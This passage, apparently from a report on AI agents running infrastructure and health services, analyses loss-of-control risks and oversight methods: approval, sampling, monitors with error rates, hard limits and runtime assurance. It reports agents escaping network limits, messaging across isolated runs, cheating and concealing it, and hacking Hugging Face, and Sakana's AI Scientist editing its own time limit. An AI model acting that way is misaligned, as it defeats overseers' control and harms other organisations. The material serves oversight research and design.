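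A fallback can also be cruder than the service it replaces. The health service in the example could extend every current prescription by 30 days while it repaired its agents, or let pharmacists give emergency supplies. Some patients would get a drug they should have stopped, but few would go without one they needed. The service could also replace the faulty agents with another supplier's, unless those had the same fault. Withdrawing agents is more likely to become impossible where a service has no crude fallback. A grid operator, for example, cannot keep using yesterday's dispatch decisions for a month.

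### Whether the agents will diverge together

A lasting loss of human control would require many agents to fail in the same way, since an agent that fails in one hospital is a local problem. Shared failures are plausible because a few companies supply most of the models, and even competing models tend to make the same mistakes. In a gradual loss of control, agents from different suppliers could go wrong in the same direction just because hospitals everywhere judge them by waiting times.

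The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains why such a problem might not fade as models improve. Better systems make fewer mistakes from a lack of knowledge, but when a system's actions consistently serve a goal the user did not intend, a more capable system pursues that goal more effectively.

In the discussion below his essay, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman doubted that the world would stay for long in the half-controlled state that the gradual version describes. He thought people would either keep the power to reverse bad changes and use it, or lose that power and then nearly everything else. If he is right, the slow decline of a grid or a health service would not last long before conditions either improved or became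 much worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an agent has to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone gives it authority over something important, and that an agent that badly misreads its instructions would fail at that stage. This is a strong reply to the idea that one carelessly worded goal could wreck a power grid. It is weaker against an agent that behaves well only until people depend on it, because that agent would pass every earlier trial. Christiano also saw a danger in correcting small failures too efficiently, because each repair removes a visible problem and people may then see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one.

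The evidence for this premise is the weakest of the four. Researchers have documented shared errors and agents that game the measures used to evaluate them, but nobody has shown that agents already running an essential service have gradually begun to act together against the people it serves, or that any of them was waiting for a chance to do so.

### The Hugging Face incident

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes incidents between May and July 2026 involving agents in OpenAI's cyber-security training and evaluations. The agents bypassed limits on their network access and exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to conceal the cheating, and broke into some of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.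 The known damage was limited. Scientific American reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

Several specialists blame carelessness. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the attack was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University called the test environment's security "extremely lax" and said the agents had done what their training taught them to do. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objected to talk of AI "civilisations" and self-sacrifice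 among the agents, according to the university.

The UN panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic security and calls this the immediate lesson. It is more worried that current training methods may give agents aims nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The two readings are compatible, because negligence explains how the agents got out but not why they cheated and hid it. Misra's explanation is that training had rewarded such behaviour. This supports part of the argument that agents' aims can diverge from what developers intend, because OpenAI had not meant to teach its agents to attack another company.

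The incident is therefore mainly evidence about the agents' aims. Many agents acted together towards something that no person had asked for, and several layers of safeguards failed at once. The incident is also limited evidence about oversight, since OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended.

The OpenAI case provides very little evidence about the spread of delegation or the harm that withdrawing it would cause. Nobody had given these agents authority over a power grid, a hospital or any other infrastructure, and no public service depended on them, so OpenAI could stop them without cutting off anyone's water or treatment. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch off the machines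 they ran on.

Experts disagree about whether developers will always be able to shut an agent down. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, told Gulf News that an agent might rent or take over outside hardware, where its developer could not unplug it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replied that today's best models need huge data centres and that few places could host them. An agent put in charge of a power grid could be hard to stop even if it never escaped, because the grid company would have its own reasons to keep it running.

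### What would strengthen or weaken each premise

Incident counts are a poor guide to whether people could lose control for good. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people use them, or that more people report incidents.

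Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many of a company's major decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* checks the Hugging Face attack against a list of warning signs, including an agent acquiring resources it has no legitimate reason to use. For infrastructure and health care, the following observations would be more informative.

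| Premise | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation spreads | Hospitals and utilities stop approving agents' actions because their peers have, even after accidents | The share of essential decisions left to agents stays level through several generations of better models |
| Oversight and fallback decline | Staff take longer each year to restore a service by hand, and fewer people train for the work | Staff keep catching planted errors, and perform as well in drills, years after delegation |
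| Withdrawal becomes too costly | An operator finds a serious fault in its agents and keeps them running because it has no alternative | An operator switches its agents off for a week at a busy time and the public is still served |
| Agents diverge together | Agents from different suppliers make the same harmful choice, or behave differently when nobody is checking | Independent checks on patients and supply find only scattered failures, which stay fixed once people repair them |

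A week without agents would test the fallback and show how much disruption withdrawing the agents would cause, if it came in winter for a grid or during flu season for a hospital. Divergence is harder to test, because agents that behave well only while someone could still replace them would provide the same years of good service as agents that serve people well regardless. Tests in which an agent has reason to believe that nobody can replace it would be more informative, if researchers could make the situation convincing without putting a real service at risk.

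## Approval, monitoring and audit by people

A person can check an AI agent's work at three points. With approval, she decides on each action before it takes effect. With monitoring, she follows the work as it happens and can change the agent's instructions or stop it. With audit, she examines finished work and the records of how the agent did it. The table compares the three for a hospital agent that orders drugs and books tests.

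| Form | What the person sees | What she can change | How long she has | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One proposed order, usually with the agent's reasons | That order | As long as the patient can wait | Any harm from the order, if she recognises the error |
| Monitoring and steering | Orders going out, and the agent's current plan | The remaining steps, and orders that nobody has acted on yet | Until the next step takes effect | Repeats of an error, and its knock-on effects |
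| Audit | Finished orders, results and logs | The rules for later orders, and some past ones | Days or weeks | The same error with later patients |

An approver has more power over a single order than a monitor or auditor does, but sees less of the pattern across orders. If the agent requests the same unnecessary scan for every patient one morning, each request may look reasonable by itself. An auditor would easily notice the pattern, but only after the patients had been scanned.

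### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, examined how hard this work is in practice. Their study, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks. A laboratory is a good place to study oversight because scientists have to defend their methods as well as their results. Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

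- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: she can see and interpret its steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its output.
- Control: she can restrict its tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others.
- Intervention: she can pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. But in the products Passi and Singh observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control. Passi and Singh suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. The fallacy in their title is the belief that putting a person into a workflow is enough to make it accountable.

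An overseer needs to see how an agent worked as well as its results, because people let the agent choose its method. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research from start to finish. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results might never have learned about this.

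### Auditing the method as well as the answer

In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent reached a correct answer by a bad method. It had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the test marked it correct. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only by tracing the agent's steps. A hospital agent that estimated a ward's drug needs from one patient might also be right one week and badly wrong the next.

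Tracing every step takes far longer than checking an answer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider this a poor substitute because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

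Auditors may also lack the records they need. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current software for building agents does not consistently produce the records needed to monitor them. Where good logs exist, software can help search them. AgentRx, a tool presented in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than existing methods at locating the step where a run failed and 22.9 points better at identifying the root cause. Such a tool helps once somebody knows that a run has failed, but in the fly task the team at first believed that the agent had succeeded.

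### Monitoring while the agent works

Someone who monitors an agent has as much information to interpret as an auditor, but less time. Many products show a scrolling log because it is easy to produce, but it does little to help a person notice that the agent has relied on a false result. Passi and Singh want builders to show a few cues that reveal a serious failure in time for the person to act.

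An example of such a cue comes from another of the laboratory's tasks, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted the two front legs as coloured lines. If the lines did not rise and fall in turn, he could see in seconds that something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong.

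But a smaller error might not show up in the same plot. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that overlooks the difference when it moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, yet the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Similarly, a pharmacist watching the total quantity of each drug ordered per hour would notice a tenfold overdose repeated across a ward, but not that the agent had swapped two patients' prescriptions.

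The laboratory team examined its agents' results after the runs instead of watching them live, so the leg plot shows what a useful cue looks like but not whether a busy person would catch the problem in time. The study describes its cases well but gives no failure rates.

### How much to specify in advance

Much of the steering happens before an agent starts. Passi and Singh use "steering" only for this stage, and divide it into configuration, such as limiting which files an agent can open, and guidance, such as explaining the task or breaking it into steps.

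The laboratory team argued about how much guidance to give the agent. A short prompt left it to work out the method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and ready-made code, and the project's supervisor worried that this could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the long prompt produced slightly better results but cost more to run. A clinic manager would face a similar choice. Writing down every exception to a renewal rule would mean doing much of the work she hoped to delegate, but the agent would decide for itself how to handle any exceptions she left out.

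Baum and colleagues want people to set the rules in advance and revise them after inspecting the work. They identify four ways this can fail. The person may specify the wrong thing, the system may translate the specification badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss the problem. Knowing which failure occurred helps an auditor decide what to repair, because rewriting a rule would not help if the rule was good and the agent ignored it.

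### Two thousand actions a day

Suppose that the hospital's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The review takes

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

which is more than two full shifts without a break. One person with eight hours would have about 14 seconds per action. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for any action that requires opening a patient's record. The hospital could hire more reviewers, but it would then lose much of the saving that led it to use an agent.

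One alternative is to review a random sample. Checking 5% of the actions, the lower limit in the last phase of Utah's prescribing pilot, would take 50 minutes a day. If 10 of the 2,000 actions are harmful, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so on most days the reviewer would see nothing wrong. If the agent keeps making errors at this rate for five days, the chance of missing them all falls to 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a persistent fault and estimate how common it is, provided that the reviewer recognises the errors, but it is unlikely to stop a rare disaster, because a single harmful action has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample.

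The hospital could instead review only high-stakes actions. If there are 60 of these a day, a reviewer could spend four minutes on each and finish in half a shift. This uses her attention much better, but somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are high-stakes, and some of them can look routine. Closing an entry on a list of overdue blood tests looks like clerical work, even when the patient takes warfarin. Baum and colleagues warn that many low-stakes actions can also add up to severe harm. An agent could postpone one patient's appointment by a week six times without taking any action classed as high-stakes.

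A third option is to let the agent decide when to ask a person. It can then ask about cases that nobody listed in advance, and Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks. But an agent asks only when it detects a reason to. The AI Scientist, for instance, did not ask before trying to extend its own time limit. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly might also learn to ask less often.

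The hospital could combine all three, because each misses different things. A reviewer could approve the high-stakes actions, answer the agent's questions and spend the rest of her time checking a random sample of everything else. The sample would show how often the agent should have asked and how often an action that seemed minor was serious. With the figures above, the approvals and the sample would take just under five hours, leaving about three for answering questions and acting on what she found.

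### Helping overseers stay able to oversee

People miss rare dangers even in short sessions, so giving them less to review does not guarantee that they will review it better. Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, some for agent developers and some for the organisations that deploy agents.

Several remedies deliberately make approval take more effort. A doctor might record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation cannot become her starting point. The screen might prompt her to state the assumption behind her approval, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Other remedies change the interface to restore awareness of the whole task. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show every change at once, so that the doctor can judge related actions together.

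Remedies that organisations could adopt include enforced breaks, shifts shared between several people, and rotation between work with the agent and work without it. Staff would regularly do the underlying job by hand to keep their ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

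Experiments support some of these ideas, though mostly in settings very different from those in which AI agents are used. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested friction with 199 people who made decisions about meals with advice from an AI. Overreliance was lower when people had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for companies that want customers to like their products.

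A flight-simulator experiment published by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in 1996 offers some support for rotation. Participants supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. Those who took the engine task back for ten minutes detected more failures of the automation afterwards than those who left it automated throughout. This suggests that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but it does not show that a day a month without an agent would preserve a doctor's judgement over several years. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their list, and they call for others to evaluate it.

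Organisations can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. They could track whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. That measure would have flagged the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refused claim. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Reviewers who miss a planted error could be given a break or retraining.

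Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurement is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge staff. Measurement can also distort the work, because a reviewer who must spend at least 20 seconds on each order can leave it open that long without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, so they seem the better choice, as long as they resemble real errors and nobody can act on one by accident.

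### Work for builders and deployers

Passi and Singh also divide the responsibility between builders and deployers. They ask builders for three things:

- A way to trace output to its origin, for example by clicking part of a result to see the steps behind it.
- Practical controls for steering an agent, with clear guidance on what each one does.
- Information suited to the user and the task, such as detailed records for an expert doing high-stakes work, and alerts and short summaries for a novice.

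They ask deployers for three more:

- Rights to relevant logs and independent review, agreed before adoption, with a definition of what counts as an incident.
- Overseers who have the time, training and authority to stop an agent or withdraw its credentials.
- Oversight at several levels, so that teams and the whole organisation review the work as well as the individual user.

The two papers divide the labour in similar ways, but Samir Passi co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The fieldwork also does not test whether the recommendations work. The advice on logs still has strong practical support, because after the air traffic failure of November 2026 the government and its contractor disagreed about whether investigators had received all the logs. It is better to settle in a contract which logs investigators will receive than to settle it in a congressional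 hearing.

### Automated failure detection

Software can examine all 2,000 actions and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report published in September 2025, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the work or refers it to a person. The need for it depends on three factors:

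- Stakes: how serious a failure would be. Handling health data is a high-stakes action, while summarising a document is usually a low-stakes one.
- Reversibility: how easily someone can correct the failure. Sending a message or deleting a record is hard to undo.
- Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed workflow.

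Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may miss critical failures or overwhelm the people who answer its alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures that show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In this mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model checks actions that could do harm. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had blocked. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

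Suppose the hospital had a monitor with the same error rates, and that 10 of its agent's 2,000 daily actions were harmful.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | about 9 | about 8 |
| False alarms | about 169 | about 8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 19 | about half |
| Time to review the alarms at 30 seconds each | about 90 minutes | about 8 minutes |

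The first stage catches about one more harmful action a day but gives staff about 160 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a harmful action could kill a patient, provided staff keep reading the alarms carefully. Someone who finds nothing wrong behind 18 of every 19 alarms may stop doing so, and could then miss the extra harmful action even though the monitor flagged it. Most alarms are false because harmful actions are so rare, even though the first stage classifies more than nine in ten actions correctly. If the agent improved and took only one harmful action a day, about 1 alarm in 180 would be real.

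These rates come from programming and would differ in a hospital. Anthropic's test also included only 52 dangerous actions, of which the monitor missed about 9, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly permit deleting its history.

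Anthropic reports that, in its experiment with 1,053 testers, a later version of the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The check stopped 800 that the testers had approved but missed only 6 that they caught, so adding their approval would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. More careful reviewers might have added more, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

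The monitor is a language model from the same company, so it may share some of the agent's weaknesses. Anthropic reduces one risk by withholding the agent's messages from the monitor, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the monitor did worse when it received both those messages and the results from the agent's tools. Human approvers usually read the agent's reasons, but a hospital could adapt Anthropic's idea by showing a doctor the patient's results before the agent's argument for renewal.

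The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the monitor stops. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the coding agent usually tries a safer approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The delay does little harm to a programmer but could do much more to a patient waiting for an urgent drug, so a hospital may want some alarms to call a person without stopping the order.

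### A renewal that someone can recall within the hour

Suppose a pharmacy waits an hour before preparing each renewal the agent sends, and the clinic can cancel the order during that hour. Monitoring can then prevent the same harm that approval would, because a doctor can withdraw a wrong renewal before the patient receives anything. With monitoring, the agent can send orders immediately, and patients do not have to wait for a doctor to reach their case.

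The hour allowed for recalling orders helps only if reviewers can keep up. If the agent sends 200 renewals an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, one doctor can check 120 of them, and the other 80 become final unchecked. Two doctors could check them all. If a monitor flagged a tenth of the orders, one doctor would have only 20 to check, which would take about ten minutes an hour, but nobody would review the errors the monitor missed. The hour offers no protection if nobody is on duty, for example at three in the morning. The clinic could test the arrangement by planting a wrong renewal at an inconvenient time and seeing whether anyone recalls it.

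An audit can still help after the hour has passed. Many drugs on Utah's list do harm over weeks, so an auditor who finds a wrong renewal a few days later can phone the patient, who may have taken only three tablets. But neither an audit of the agent's file nor a longer recall period would reveal a medicine that the patient never mentioned.

### A switching action that takes effect at once

When an agent opens a breaker on a power grid, the current stops before an operator can read the log entry. Closing the breaker again may restore the supply, but it cannot undo an injury or the overload of another line. Approval, unlike monitoring or audit, lets a person prevent harm from that action.

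Approval is practical for planned work, such as isolating a line for repair. An engineer has hours to test the whole sequence in a simulation, and a complete plan gives her more to judge than a stream of single requests. But her approval can go out of date if another line fails between her review and the work. It should expire after a set time, and the control system should confirm before each step that the grid is still in the state she assumed. Monitoring also helps if the agent has to pause between steps, because an operator who sees an unexpected reading after one breaker opens can stop the agent from opening the next.

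In an emergency, the operator may not have time to check the agent's proposed action properly. If her approval is required, she must then approve it blindly or do nothing. Reviewing a sample of past switching actions would not help her, although it might show that the agent needs different rules. People can still control such an action, but only by deciding beforehand which switches the agent can operate and under what conditions.

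## Limits built into the system and autonomy granted in stages

When nobody is on duty or has time to check an agent's action, protection has to come from limits that people set beforehand and the agent cannot change.

### Narrow permissions and actions that people can undo

An agent that renews blood-pressure tablets has to read patients' records and send one kind of order. It doesn't need to delete records, alter other doctors' orders or open the payroll, so its account should not allow it to. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes ways to apply it, such as spending caps and credentials that work only with particular tools. A clinic could also cap orders. If its agent can send at most 40 renewals an hour, a fault that starts at three in the morning can produce no more than 200 wrong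 orders before staff arrive at eight.

Even with narrow permissions, the agent can still renew the wrong tablets. The survey therefore adds dry runs, which show what an action would do without carrying it out, and compensating actions, which offset effects that cannot be undone. A pharmacy cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed, but it can phone her and deliver the right ones. Designers can also make some actions easier to undo. For example, an agent that tidies a hospital's records could be allowed only to hide entries, while a separate program deletes them after 30 days.

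### Hard limits and a separate safety system

A pump's controller can reject any chlorine dose above a fixed maximum, no matter who requests it or why. It can also limit how fast the dose changes, which gives sensors and people time to detect a mistake. The local controls in Google's data centres checked the cooling AI's instructions in this way.

A limit offers little protection if the agent can edit the software that enforces it. Industrial plants avoid this problem by giving the safety system its own sensors and wiring. *Design, construction, and initial operation of a 30-ton Water-based Liquid scintillator detector* (2026) describes a physics experiment with such a system at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Float switches at the top of each tank send a signal to the ordinary controller and, separately, to a safety circuit that shuts the equipment down if a tank overfills.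 Valves with a battery backup close if the power fails, and staff can run the pumps by hand without the controller. No AI agent runs these tanks. If one did, it could instruct the controller to add too much water, but it could not use the controller to stop the float switches from signaling the safety circuit.

Sharma and Pursiainen note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A second AI would be a weaker safeguard because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults.

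### Runtime assurance in a water tank

An emergency shutdown stops the process, but a plant may need a safeguard that acts earlier and keeps the process running. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple, verified one when the system nears a safety boundary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

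Suppose an agent fills a town's water tank when electricity is cheap. The tank overflows at 5 metres, and customers lose pressure below 1 metre. The level can rise by at most 2 cm a minute and fall by at most 3 cm a minute. A monitor reads the level every minute, and the reading may be wrong by 5 cm. The backup controller can only close the inlet, which takes 3 minutes, or start a standby pump, which takes 5 minutes and can then keep up with demand. An engineer would set the limits as follows:

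1. Near the top, up to 1 minute may pass before the next reading and 3 more before the inlet closes. In 4 minutes the level can rise 4 × 2 = 8 cm.
2. Adding 5 cm for the sensor gives a margin of 13 cm, so the backup must take over at a reading of 4.87 metres.
3. Near the bottom, the delay is 1 + 5 = 6 minutes, in which the level can fall 6 × 3 = 18 cm. With the sensor error, the backup must take over at 1.23 metres.
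4. Between 1.23 and 4.87 metres, the agent's commands pass through unchanged.
5. After a takeover, the agent regains control only when the level is well inside the limits, say between 1.6 and 4.5 metres. Otherwise control could switch back and forth every minute.

At a true level of 4.96 metres the tank has not overflowed, but if the inlet is fully open, it may overflow before the valve closes. Engineers therefore separate the states that are acceptable now from the smaller set that the backup can keep acceptable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the smaller set "recoverable" and describes setting a margin in the same way, from the fastest possible change and the time between checks. The water-treatment testbed in *HyPLC* (2019) also has trigger levels inside the true safety thresholds.

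Engineers can calculate the limits without predicting what the agent will do, because the calculation depends only on the tank, the valve, the pump and the sensor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. The water company could replace its language model without recalculating the limits. They add that engineers using this method still need some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the method as a complement to testing and verification for learned systems too complex to verify completely.

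The protection depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to design it. If a main bursts and the level falls by 6 cm a minute, it can drop 36 cm before the standby pump starts. With the sensor error, the tank could be down to 0.82 metres by then, and the pump might not keep up afterwards.

A real example comes from fighter aircraft, where a person is the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Waterworks staff might likewise switch off a backup that closed the inlet every night for no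 good reason.

Runtime assurance needs a boundary that engineers can write down and measure, so it can enforce a maximum dose but cannot determine whether a patient still needs the drug. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws this distinction for agents that change cloud systems. Runtime shields usually enforce formal limits, while a check on whether a proposed change makes sense can give only a probable answer.

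### A fallback that staff have practised

The tank's backup can keep the water within its limits, but it cannot plan maintenance or buy electricity. For a long outage, the company needs a fallback that people can run and have practised. Suppose a hospital's plan is to order drugs on paper if its agent fails. If staff need 40 minutes to find the forms and reach the pharmacy, and an urgent patient can wait only 20, the plan doesn't work. A timed drill would reveal the problem before a real failure.

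The drill should also test whether the fallback depends on the system it replaces. Paper forms are of little use if the only current list of patients' medicines is on a server the agent manages. The hospital could print the list every few hours, or keep a copy on a computer the agent cannot reach.

### Principles for AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) in December 2025. The document is voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and sets out four principles:

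- Understand AI, including its risks and what staff need to know about it.
- Consider whether AI suits the particular job, and whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance, and test the AI away from the live plant first.
- Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions by itself, and language models can invent plausible but false information. An operator who acted on an invented pressure reading could damage equipment or hurt someone.

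The agencies define safety as physical safety but do not say which decisions count as safety decisions. Shutting down an overheating boiler clearly counts. Setting a chlorine dose is less clear, because it is routine plant operation but a wrong dose can make people ill. A cautious reading would treat the choice of any setting that can cause injury as a safety decision, unless something other than the language model limits that setting.

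The document does not rule out AI control, but it advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure that every process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. It also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. An agent outside the plant's network could read tank levels but could not operate the pumps. This protects the plant better than any rule about what the agent should do, but it works only if the agent's job is to advise.

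### "Careful adoption of agentic AI services"

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, sorts the risks of agents into five groups. The table applies these groups to a hospital.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone else uses its identity | A booking agent can also change billing records |
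| Design and configuration | The setup is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An agent goes on using access that the hospital withdrew that morning |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or follows a malicious instruction | An agent with the goal of keeping servers running blocks security updates, because they require a restart |
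| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass faults to one another | A stock agent invents a figure, and a purchasing agent orders from it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result | Three agents' logs each show part of a wrong referral |

The agencies tell organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should then widen the agent's access and independence in phases, and reduce them after failures. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agent should be unable to change its own permissions or write to the logs that record its actions. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

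Narrower access would have prevented some earlier failures, such as when the gym booking agent removed a stranger from the waiting list. The advice to start with low-risk tasks is harder to apply to a task that is risky from the start. A hospital can let an agent book routine appointments for a year, but a good record at booking is weak evidence that the agent can adjust insulin.

### What neither document measures

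Both documents tell organisations to widen or withdraw an AI system's role according to how well it performs, but neither explains how to measure whether it performs well enough. CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, but suggest no values or method for choosing them. Their worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures, has precise targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

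ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to let an agent do more, but they do not specify an acceptable failure rate, how many cases to test or what level of confidence to require. They also concede that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests, and that these tests only partly reflect real use. They write that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

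The agencies were reasonable not to set a single threshold, because none would suit both an email assistant and a chlorine pump. But they could have explained how an organisation should choose its own and how much evidence it would need. Without that guidance, a manager could call almost any uneventful trial a success.

### How many clean cases are enough

Staged autonomy means removing human approval step by step as evidence of safe performance accumulates. In Utah's prescribing pilot, for example, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out. If a stage has no failures, statistics can be used to estimate how strong that evidence of safety is.

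If an agent fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent handles n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 250 cases, that is 1.2%. An agent with a 1.2% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 250 cases without a failure, and would then cause about 12 failures in the next 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a clinic would need about 30,000 cases without a failure, which would take 300 days at 100 renewals a day.

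Several things can make the true bound worse than 3/*n*:

- A failure occurs. With one failure in 250 cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.9%.
- Reviewers miss failures. If they would notice only 40% of harmful renewals, 250 apparently clean cases show a rate below 3%, and not 1.2%.
- The cases are not independent. If 250 renewals come from 50 patients, and an error about a patient affects all of that patient's renewals, the clinic has only 50 independent cases and a bound of 6%.
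- The company starts again after each failure. An agent with a 1.2% failure rate has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts at 250 cases.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines reliability claims for software whose failures may be correlated. A clinic can protect itself by deciding before the trial what counts as a failure and what happens after one.

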